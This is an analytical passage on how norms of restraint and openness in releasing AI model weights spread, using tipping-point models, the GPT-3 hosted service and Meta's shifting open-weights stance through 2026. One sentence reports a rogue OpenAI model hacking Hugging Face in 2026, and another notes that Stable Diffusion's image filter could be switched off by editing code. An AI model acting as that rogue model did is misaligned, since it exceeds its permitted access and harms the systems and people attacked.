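Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were about a third of the states that then existed. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines reached the same proportion in May 1997, when 60 states supported a ban. By December, 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that these states ratified it, but most were only signing it at that point, and it took effect in 1999.)

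The one-third threshold is a pattern in past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They add that some states matter more than others. A country that neither made nor used land mines gave up nothing by supporting the ban. France and Britain produced mines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped to set off the cascade. South Africa mattered because its moral standing under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments in particular.

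The land mine campaign also had an advantage that a campaign about model weights would lack. Norms seem to spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when few steps separate the act from the injury. Campaigners could show photographs of people maimed by mines. In 2020, the harms people feared from language models were mostly spam and propaganda, and many steps separate downloading a model from injuring someone.

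### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, proposed a mechanism that can produce a tipping point. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person may wait for 80 others. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person, for instance because the police are less likely to arrest any one member of a large crowd.

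If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number, the person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window but nobody follows. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one deranged troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds were almost identical.

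The same arithmetic applies to ten AI developers deciding whether to withhold their weights. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer at 0 withholds because it thinks its model is dangerous, the developer at 1 follows, and in the end all ten withhold. If the developer with a threshold of 3 had a threshold of 4 instead, the cascade would stop early:

| Round | Withholding, with thresholds 0 to 9 | Withholding, after one threshold changes from 3 to 4 |
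|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, three developers are withholding by the third round, and none of the others will withhold until at least four already are. Seven more developers now release their weights, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, a change that a survey of their attitudes would hardly detect.

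Granovetter writes the general rule as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by round t and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. The process stops where F(r) = r, when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. If 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve around 25, the equation gives about four rioters when the standard deviation is 12 and nearly 100 when it is 13.

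In the simplest version of the model, nobody leaves the riot after joining, but developers decide again with each new AI model. If all ten are withholding and the one with a threshold of 5 publishes, the developer that needed nine others to withhold now has only eight and publishes too. The developers with thresholds of 8, 7 and 6 then publish in turn, which leaves five still withholding.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a threshold model on groups whose members' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. Each person had to weigh the benefit of breaking the norm against the penalty for being out of step. In 96% of the groups, the model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that had become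 harmful survived. The researchers who mocked OpenAI in 2019 were imposing this kind of penalty for departing from the openness norm.

Two people may have the same threshold for quite different reasons, and Granovetter warns against inferring from a group's behaviour that its members came to share a norm. For example, a developer that fears misuse and a developer that sells access to its model could both have a threshold of 0.

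### A committed minority

Researchers can rarely vary the number of people pushing for change in a real community, so Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, did this in artificial ones. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

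The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the members. They won a few converts, but all of these eventually went back to the old name, and at the end only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new one. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and most ordinary participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failing and succeeding.

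Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model it depends, for instance, on how many past meetings people consider when choosing a name. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* and found average tipping points of 24% in simulations and 27% in empirical work, with a range from 10% to 43%. In a group of thirty AI developers, that range is three to about thirteen developers. Everall and colleagues also describe rapid change in susceptible groups as possible rather than inevitable.

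The naming experiment probably makes norm change look easier than it would be for AI developers. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match. A developer may gain most by publishing while its rivals withhold, because users will choose the only free model. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, those who move early in a collective action problem often suffer for it, even when everyone has reason to want the change. The confederates also never gave in, whereas OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after nine months. Everall and colleagues count a norm as having tipped once a majority has adopted it, but majority adoption would be of little use if the remaining developers published dangerous weights.

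### One release is enough

A norm of restraint in releasing model weights needs much more compliance than a ban on land mines to have a practical effect. A partial ban on land mines still does some good, but one developer that publishes its weights can undo the restraint of all the others.

Suppose *n* developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each withholds the weights with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the weights stay private is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. This simple calculation gives discouraging results:

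| Chance that each developer withholds | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

About 65% of the world's states had joined the land mine treaty by the end of 1997, which was a major success for the campaigners. But if ten developers were each 65% likely to withhold their model weights, the chance that all ten did so would be about 1%.

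The 60% figure assumes that developers decide independently. If they copy each other, as they do in a cascade, their decisions tend to go the same way. In the extreme case where all ten copy one leader, the chance that nobody publishes is 95%. But imitation cannot help against a developer that doesn't care what the others do. Developers also face the decision again with each generation of models. With ten independent developers and three generations, 95% compliance each time gives only about a 21% chance that no dangerous weights become public.

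Persuasion raises *p*, but weights are also more likely to stay private when *n* is small. If only three organisations can afford to train a model and each has a 95% chance of complying, the weights stay private about 86% of the time. Between 2020 and 2022, the cost of training limited how many organisations had weights to release, so keeping them private depended much less on a norm.

### GPT-3 behind an interface

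GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computation to train. It could translate, answer trivia questions and correct grammar when given a few examples in its instructions. Readers generally could not tell its fake news articles from real ones. It was therefore better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, which OpenAI had worried about in 2019.

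OpenAI tried not to draw attention to the GPT-3 paper. An employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper by some months and then made it big and dull, with many graphs and no prominent samples of the model's writing. OpenAI did not publish a blog post about it. In June 2020, however, the company announced that it would sell access to the model through an API, its first commercial product. Early customers shared what they had made, including working software code, and by late July GPT-3 was famous.

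Around January 2020, OpenAI's researchers wanted the interface so that colleagues could easily try the model, because they learned more about it when more people used it. They soon realised that it might be good enough to sell. The employee said that OpenAI had some incentive to make money and that a product would help its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019.

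When OpenAI announced the service, it gave three reasons for not publishing the model instead: selling access would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and a hosted service would let it respond to misuse. The company vetted developers who wanted to build products on GPT-3 and could cut them off if they broke its rules. This gave OpenAI more control than staged release had, since it could block one harmful use and permit the rest. The service also addressed a complaint from 2019 by letting academics study the largest model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, although they could not inspect its parameters.

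Shevlane calls the underlying strategy a "compute moat". A developer trains a model too expensive for most others to copy, then decides who may use it and for what. He does not claim that OpenAI planned it this way, and allows that protection against misuse may have been a bonus of a business strategy. The moat lasted longer than some at OpenAI had expected, including one employee who had predicted a year at best. Outsiders had matched GPT-2 within months, but when Shevlane finished his research in February 2022, nobody had published a model on the scale of GPT-3.

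### The models that nobody sold

OpenAI's example does not explain all the restraint of this period, because other large laboratories withheld models they were not selling. In 2019 Facebook withheld Pluribus, a program that played poker better than the best professionals, because people could have used it to cheat online. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but withheld its weights, citing problems of safety and bias. A few weeks later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, and did not release it. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft withheld the model because of worries about machine-written text.

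The restraint was sometimes only symbolic. Microsoft published another chatbot, DialoGPT, without the small piece of code needed to generate replies. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the researchers linked to them on the project's page.

As models grew, companies kept the largest ones private. Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly trained Megatron-Turing NLG, DeepMind trained Gopher, and Huawei in China and a South Korean company also built large models. They all developed these models for research and kept them in-house. Google announced LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in 2021 and the much larger PaLM in April 2022, and withheld the weights of both.

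Google is the most interesting of these companies because it had no language-model service to protect. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, said that ethical concerns were the main reason for withholding such models. She said her managers worried that generative models would reach people who would misuse them, and Google was wary of using them even in its internal products. If Google had withheld the models only for profit, it would presumably have been keener to use them itself.

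Google also published some large models, including T5 in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021. It had trained both mainly to fill in missing passages, whereas LaMDA was built to hold a conversation and could more obviously be used to deceive people. Google's decisions could therefore reflect a judgement about risk, although its researchers may simply have had different managers. DeepMind also kept its language models private, citing misuse as one reason, but in 2021 it published AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has obvious benefits for medicine.

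### Copying the hosted service

Two young companies followed OpenAI's approach closely. AI21 Labs, which had deferred to OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2, and Cohere, a Canadian start-up, both trained models similar to GPT-3 and sold access through an API. Their usage rules also closely resembled OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use often linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter by mistake, so whoever drafted them had evidently worked from OpenAI's documents. In China, the server manufacturer Inspur also offered a large model through an API.

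An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company made its documentation public partly to shape how people thought about governing language models. OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications before they went live, which he said was rare among companies with APIs. He said commercial services had few precedents to challenge, whereas OpenAI had challenged an established norm among researchers with GPT-2 in 2019.

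In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint best practices for deploying language models. The companies recommended that developers forbid harmful uses, enforce their rules with measures such as content filters and monitoring, document their models' weaknesses, and share what they learned about safety. Other organisations publicly supported the practices, including Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff.

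This was the closest the period came to a written norm, but it did not forbid publishing weights. Several of the recommendations can work only for a hosted model, so they suited companies that already sold access to one. The three companies that wrote it described good conduct for their own kind of business and left open whether other kinds of release were wrong.

### The groups that published

EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteers, set out to make an open copy of GPT-3. One of its leaders was Connor Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish his replica of GPT-2. Leahy still worried about AI. He told Shevlane that by showing how well large models worked, OpenAI had done possibly one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. But now that everyone knew, he thought researchers with little money needed an open model to study so that they could make later ones safer.

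EleutherAI had the skills but not the computers. Google's free computing programme, which had supported the copies of GPT-2, could not supply enough computing power, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to let EleutherAI train a model and give it away if the group would test CoreWeave's hardware and advise the company on what to buy. A worldwide shortage of chips then delayed CoreWeave's orders. EleutherAI published a model of 6 billion parameters in summer 2021 and one of 20 billion in February 2022, still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

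In March 2021, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team during the GPT-2 affair, criticised Google's part in the project. He wrote in his newsletter that Google published principles for responsible AI while helping others release models it could avoid responsibility for. A member of EleutherAI replied that the head of Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a full-size copy of GPT-3. It published smaller versions for anyone to download but gave the largest model's weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. This was still more access than OpenAI had allowed, since it had never given researchers GPT-3's weights. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access had held back work on bias and toxicity in large models, yet Meta restricted access too, saying it did so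 to prevent misuse. It used a similar application process for its LLaMA models the following year.

In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, to anyone who accepted its licence. The licence forbade uses such as giving medical advice, creating false information in order to harm people, and passing off machine-written text as human. BigScience was a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face, and it trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. It wanted more than a few companies to be able to examine such models fully. Hugging Face had held back its own copy of GPT-2 in 2019 until OpenAI published the original, but it helped to publish BLOOM, a model a hundred times larger, while GPT-3's weights were still private.

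A licence of this kind gives a hospital or a company good reason to avoid the forbidden uses, since a court might enforce the terms, but an anonymous propagandist can ignore it. BigScience had thus accepted that its model could do harm, but had chosen a remedy that does little to stop the people most likely to cause it.

Stability AI, a start-up based in London, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August under a similar licence. It had paid for the computing, while academics in Munich and staff at the software company Runway had done much of the research. OpenAI was then offering its image generator, DALL-E 2, through a hosted service with a waiting list, and Google had declined to release a similar system, Imagen, because of possible misuse. Stable Diffusion ran on a good home computer, and users could switch off its filter for sexual images by editing a few lines of code.

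Stable Diffusion also showed that the cost of training could give little protection outside language models. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, put that cost at about $600,000, which a great many organisations could afford. The company sold a hosted version for people who didn't want to run the model themselves, and in October it announced that it had raised $101 million. Publishing weights, like withholding them, could evidently attract investors.

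### Cascade or shared interest?

Nearly every organisation that had trained a model like GPT-3 by early 2022 was withholding it, a share well above any plausible tipping point, including the third that Finnemore and Sikkink estimate. But they counted states that had publicly supported a ban or given women the vote, and few AI companies had publicly endorsed a duty to withhold weights. Granovetter's warning also applies. If seven developers out of ten sell access to their models, all seven may have a threshold of 0, meaning they would withhold whatever the others did. They would then all withhold at once, as if in a cascade, without any of them having influenced another.

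The next table compares the reasons companies gave, or others reported, with what the companies stood to gain. The last column is a judgement based on each company's business at the time.

| Developer and model | Access | Reason for withholding | Commercial interest in withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | Hosted service | Revenue, the difficulty of running the model, control of misuse | Strong, since GPT-3 was its first product |
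| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 | Hosted service | Presented the service as a way to widen access to AI | Strong, since it sold access |
| Cohere, its language models | Hosted service | Usage rules against harmful applications | Strong, since it sold access |
| Microsoft, Turing-NLG | None for the public | Risks of generated text, according to an OpenAI employee | Moderate, since its software could use the model |
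| DeepMind, Gopher | None for the public | Misuse, among other reasons | Moderate, since it protected a research lead |
| Google, LaMDA and PaLM | None for the public at first | Misuse and other ethical concerns, according to a former employee | Moderate, since it had a lead to protect but no product |
| Meta, OPT-175B | Weights for approved researchers | Misuse | Weak, since it sold no such service |

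Self-interest is enough to explain why the companies that sold access withheld their models' weights. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that some observers said at the time that secrecy arrived just as the models became economically useful, and that it would let their creators capture more of the value. AI21 and Cohere clearly imitated OpenAI, as one might expect of young companies seeking credibility. But OpenAI had also shown them how to make money, so their imitation is poor evidence that they felt any obligation to withhold weights.

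OpenAI's own conduct is further evidence of this. In November 2019 it published the full GPT-2, partly because others had already released similar models. By the end of July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, and approved researchers could get OPT-175B. Publishing GPT-3 would by then have added much less to what malicious users could already obtain, yet OpenAI had still not published it when it retired the original version in January 2024. Fear of misuse had become a weaker reason to withhold GPT-3, while the commercial reasons remained. However, OpenAI did publish the weights of Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, in September 2022, which fits its claim that it was judging models by their risks.

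The case for a cascade rests mainly on Google, Microsoft and Meta, which withheld models they were not selling. One of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI believed that the GPT-2 affair had changed the incentives by teaching journalists to ask about the dangers of new models. If so, that would be the pressure for legitimacy that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. Meta's behaviour is particularly suggestive because it restricted access to its largest model even though its researchers disliked such restrictions and it had no service to protect. It may have expected criticism if it released the model openly.

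This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Google, Microsoft and Facebook made their decisions quietly and Shevlane could not interview the people who made them. Google's managers may have worried about misuse without caring what other laboratories did, in which case they were following their consciences rather than a norm. The companies may also have feared scandal, since a large company can lose a great deal if it releases a racist chatbot, whether or not its rivals release theirs.

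In a cascade, those who have adopted a norm put pressure on those who have not, but there was little such pressure in this case. Clark criticised Google for helping EleutherAI, and in September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a member of the United States Congress, asked the government to act on the release of Stable Diffusion. But Clark had been one of the norm's original promoters, and Eshoo was a politician. The large laboratories, which had the most reason to defend a norm of restraint if they believed in one, mostly let the violations pass. They mounted no campaign against BigScience or Stability AI like the one that states and charities mounted against land mines.

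On balance, commercial interest and the cost of training explain most of the restraint between 2020 and 2022. A weak norm probably also influenced some large companies, but it did not extend far beyond them. EleutherAI's volunteers and BigScience's academics looked for approval to their own communities, which still expected people to share their work.

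## Opposing a norm: Meta's case for open weights

In 2022 Meta gave the full weights of OPT-175B only to researchers it approved. Two years later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted open weights to become the industry standard. By October 2026 Meta was again withholding the weights of its best model. In between, Meta probably did more than any other large company to oppose the idea that developers should hold back powerful models.

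### How to resist a norm

Bloomfield (2015) argues in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* that scholars had mostly studied successful campaigns for new norms, and so had neglected the people who stop such campaigns. He uses the term *norm antipreneur* for someone who defends an entrenched norm against a proposed new one.

Norm entrepreneurs have to show both that the existing norm does harm and that the new one would do better. Antipreneurs need to rebut only one of these claims. They can call the warnings alarmist, which often works because most people prefer what they have until it fails catastrophically. They can also attack the remedy, which is untested and whose supporters are easy to portray as dreamers.

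New norms also need precedents, and Bloomfield argues that an opponent can stop these from building up by blocking each attempt to apply the norm. Bloomfield therefore doubts that disputes over how to apply a new norm usually strengthen it. Other scholars had argued that such disputes usually strengthen norms, because people work out what the norms mean.

Formal rules can give the antipreneur a further advantage. The International Whaling Commission can change its quotas only by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling reached that majority by bringing in new members, which raised the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and then won a ban on commercial whaling. Japan had been defending the existing norm and now had to overturn a new one. When Bloomfield wrote, the commission's 89 members were about evenly split, so Japan would have needed some 89 new members on its side to win a vote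 in which every member took part. (Bloomfield says about 45, but that would have given it only two thirds.) Japan left the commission in 2019.

The political scientist Clifford Bob describes contests in which neither side has this advantage. He studied the American gun lobby and evangelical groups that fought liberal campaigns abroad, and found that both sides built coalitions, looked for friendly forums and smeared their opponents. He calls the two sides *rival entrepreneurs* because each promotes its own norm. Bloomfield accepts this when no norm is entrenched, and adds two intermediate roles. The last column below illustrates how the roles could apply to model weights.

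| Role | Aim | What an AI developer in this role might do |
|---|---|---|
| Norm entrepreneur | Replace the existing norm | Campaign for withholding dangerous weights |
| Competitor entrepreneur | Replace it with something different | Propose compulsory testing instead |
| Rival entrepreneur | Promote an opposing norm | Campaign for all developers to publish |
| Creative resister | Concede a little to save the rest | Publish most models and withhold a few |
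| Antipreneur | Keep the existing norm intact | Deny the danger and block new rules |

Meta's role depended on its audience. Academic researchers had long expected one another to share their work, and no law required developers to withhold weights, so Meta was defending the status quo when it addressed academics and legislators. But most of its large competitors were withholding their weights, whatever their motives, and Meta was asking them to change that practice.

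### A leak and a licence

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size. As with OPT-175B, researchers had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept approving applications, and said its approach still balanced responsibility with openness. Restricted access is fragile because it fails if any recipient leaks the weights. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of no leak would have been about 37%.

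US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg in June to complain about the weak safeguards. By then Meta had some reason to welcome the leak. Volunteers had quickly made LLaMA run on laptops and trained it to follow instructions. A Google researcher wrote in a leaked memo that Meta was the clear winner because it had gained a planet's worth of free labour.

In July Meta published Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, for almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. It also published a statement of support for its open approach, signed by executives, investors and academics. But Meta withheld the version with 34 billion parameters, saying it hadn't had time to test it adequately by simulating attacks. This suggests that Meta didn't think publishing was always right.

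Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, made the antipreneur's first argument, that the problem didn't exist. He said it was preposterous to think AI would take over the world. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would end open AI research. This attack on opponents' motives fits the tactics Bob describes, and OpenAI's critics had made a similar one in 2019.

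Meta and IBM then founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 organisations, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, NASA and several universities. The alliance gave Meta the kind of platform that norm entrepreneurs need, but most of these members already had reasons to favour openness. Chipmakers sell hardware to people who run their own models, Hugging Face hosts the model files, and universities can't afford to train such models themselves.

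### The letter of July 2024

Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version has 405 billion parameters. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) called it the first open-source model to match the industry's best. He compared it with Linux, a free operating system that companies now use more widely than the commercial Unix systems it once competed with, and predicted that AI would develop the same way.

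AI researchers had shared their work for years, but nobody had expected a company to give away a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In his letter, Zuckerberg went beyond defending the custom of sharing. He wanted such releases to become normal, which made him a rival norm entrepreneur.

He was frank about what Meta would gain. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If outside developers improved Llama, Meta would benefit from their work. He also said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue the way it would undercut a closed provider's.

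He did not claim that every model should be public. He proposed assessing harm by comparing what a model could teach someone with what they could quickly find through a search engine, which is a version of marginal risk. In an interview that April, he had said Meta would stop publishing if a change in a model's abilities made release irresponsible. He therefore accepted the restraint norm in principle, but disagreed with its supporters about whether any existing model was dangerous enough for it to apply.

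### Blocking a law

An antipreneur's advantage is greatest in a legislature, where the existing rules stay in place if no bill passes. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down.

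Developers cannot shut down copies of their models on other people's computers, so Wiener amended the bill to apply the shutdown rule only to models under the developer's control. He also transferred responsibility for a fine-tuned model to anyone who spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Meta still opposed the bill, using the same arguments that Bloomfield made against an untested remedy. It told Wiener that the bill would deter developers from publishing models, make AI less safe and rely on standards that did not yet exist.

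Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. It's hard to credit Meta with the veto, because OpenAI and Google, which withheld their best models, also opposed the bill, as did investors and some prominent academics. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He did not base his veto on openness. Still, the veto prevented a precedent that supporters of restraint could have cited in other states.

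### Careful, closed and partly open again

Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and critics alleged that Meta had trained it on answers to the tests used to rank it. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He linked this caution to the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

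The table shows what Meta did in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's own apps, and an API for selected partners |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Hosted, with the weights withheld |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights, under a standard open-source licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted, with no decision announced on the weights |
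| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Hosted, with the weights withheld |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Fortune (2026) pointed out in April that Muse Spark was more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, since most developers couldn't buy access to it. According to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*, Wang told Bloomberg that the model had triggered warnings in high-risk areas, particularly biology, early in training. Meta had said at launch, in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the finished model was within safe margins "given its deployment context". The two statements are compatible because some of the protection came from guardrails around the hosted model.

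Meta then changed course quickly. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta did not mention open source when it launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August. Five days later Meta published Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI was safest when many people had it, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible they claimed to be. He also gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. In September he repeated on a podcast that training stronger models without releasing them was "quite dangerous", as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported.

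Meta kept its promise in October by publishing Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. But three days earlier, Meta had introduced two newer models, Muse Wonder and a larger version of it, as its most capable, and offered them only as a service.

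In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, and contrasts this with Zuckerberg's podcast remarks. The two men did not strictly contradict each other, because Zuckerberg had attacked laboratories that gave the public no access at all, and anyone could pay to use Muse Wonder. But Zuckerberg had gone from wanting other companies to publish the weights of their best models in 2024 to mainly wanting them to let people use those models in 2026.

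Bloomfield would probably call Meta a creative resister by this point. It still defended publishing weights in general but had given up the claim that the best models should be public. This is a large concession, since people who favour restraint usually worry most about the newest and most capable models. But Meta's new position doesn't quite match the restraint norm, because Wang described a general practice of keeping the best technology closed, whether or not it is dangerous.

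### Four frames

Meta's arguments between 2023 and 2026 fall into four groups. Each group connects open weights to a norm that some audience already held, as Finnemore and Sikkink say a successful frame should.

| Frame | Meta's claim | Existing norm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety through scrutiny | More people can find and fix flaws in open systems | Security experts should be able to inspect the systems that people rely on |
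| Spread of power | No company or government should control the strongest AI | Powerful institutions need checks and balances |
| National competition | America must lead in open models or China will | A government should protect its country's technological lead |
| Science | Researchers need models they can study and build on | Scientists share their work |

**Scrutiny.** OpenAI had also borrowed from computer security in 2019, but to argue for the opposite policy. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The case supports Zuckerberg's position by showing that a provider's safeguards can get in a defender's way.

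The comparison with open-source software does not hold for updates. Zuckerberg says open systems are more secure partly because people can easily move to the latest version, but an attacker with a model that helps him write malware has no reason to replace it with one that refuses. Biological risk is an even harder problem for his argument. He admits that there are few precedents for judging it. He proposes controlling dangerous materials, developing cures faster and changing strategy if harmful cases appear, but a company can apply a new strategy only to models whose weights it has not yet published.

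**Power.** Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. The example works because a lawsuit has two sides, and equally good lawyers roughly cancel each other out. If someone uses a model to engineer a disease, having the same model helps the people threatened by it much less. Zuckerberg answers that the authorities will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. This answer is more convincing for software, where the skill used to find a vulnerability also helps to fix it, than for diseases, where defenders must also test and manufacture a vaccine.

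The argument also supports wide access more directly than it supports open weights, since a free hosted service would give everyone a superintelligent lawyer. Open weights also protect users if the provider raises its prices or cuts them off. Meta does not give users of Muse Wonder this benefit.

**Competition.** In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal weights that fit on a small drive, and would mainly deprive start-ups and universities. But weights stolen by one foreign government are still unavailable to most criminals, so the argument has little bearing on misuse by anyone else. By 2026 Chinese companies led in open weights, and he argued that the United States should compete by removing obstacles, such as restrictions on training data, rather than by banning foreign models.

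He also supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Giving away models while restricting chips makes sense if chips are the scarcer resource and the models are safe. According to Kitson, Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes the spread of its principles abroad. Someone who thought the model dangerous would see their use of it as the policy's main drawback.

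**Science.** Meta originally argued that researchers without large computers needed a model like LLaMA to study. This frame fits the openness norm best, though Meta only partly met the norm, because other researchers could test the Llama models but lacked the data and code to reproduce them. In 2026 Zuckerberg used the frame to defend *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs), writing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. But Llama 2's licence had banned using its outputs to improve other companies' language models, and Meta did not drop the ban until Llama 3.1.

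### Persuasion, supply and other causes

Open weights spread widely after 2023, but that does not prove that Meta persuaded anyone. Other developers might have accepted its arguments, used its models without caring about the arguments, or released weights for their own reasons. The following evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

| Evidence | Meta persuaded them | Meta supplied them | They had their own reasons |
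|---|---|---|---|
| Their stated reasons | They repeat Meta's arguments or credit it | They praise Llama's quality or price | They mention their own customers, staff or government |
| Timing | They change after Meta's statements | They change after Meta's releases | They change after some other event |
| Their response when Meta closes a model | They keep publishing and criticise Meta | They look for another supplier | They carry on as before |
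| Internal documents | They discuss what developers owe others | They compare models' performance | They discuss revenue or national policy |

The evidence for supply is good. The newsletter Memorandum puts downloads of Llama models at 1.2 billion. Within weeks of the 2023 leak, Stanford researchers turned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot for less than $600. The Chinese company 01.AI based the design of its Yi models on Llama's, and DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1 built on Llama. When Meta withheld Muse Spark, *Life After Llama* reported concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on the earlier models.

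Examples of persuasion are harder to find. The French company Mistral is the best candidate, because two of its founders had helped to create LLaMA at Meta. In September 2023 it published its first model with almost no restrictions. But the two founders may have brought their belief in openness to Meta rather than learned it there, and by February 2024 Mistral was withholding the weights of its largest model.

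The most striking statement from a rival came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. This was moral language, and OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. However, Altman was answering questions from the public days after the success of DeepSeek-R1, and he had made no such admission in the well over a year that Meta had been making its case.

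American policy texts resemble Meta's arguments more closely. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised support for open models and said, much as Zuckerberg had, that they could become global standards. Meta had lobbied for such policies, but so had many others, and DeepSeek had meanwhile given officials a reason to worry about Chinese standards. The plan encouraged openness but left each developer to decide whether to publish, and did not describe publishing as an obligation.

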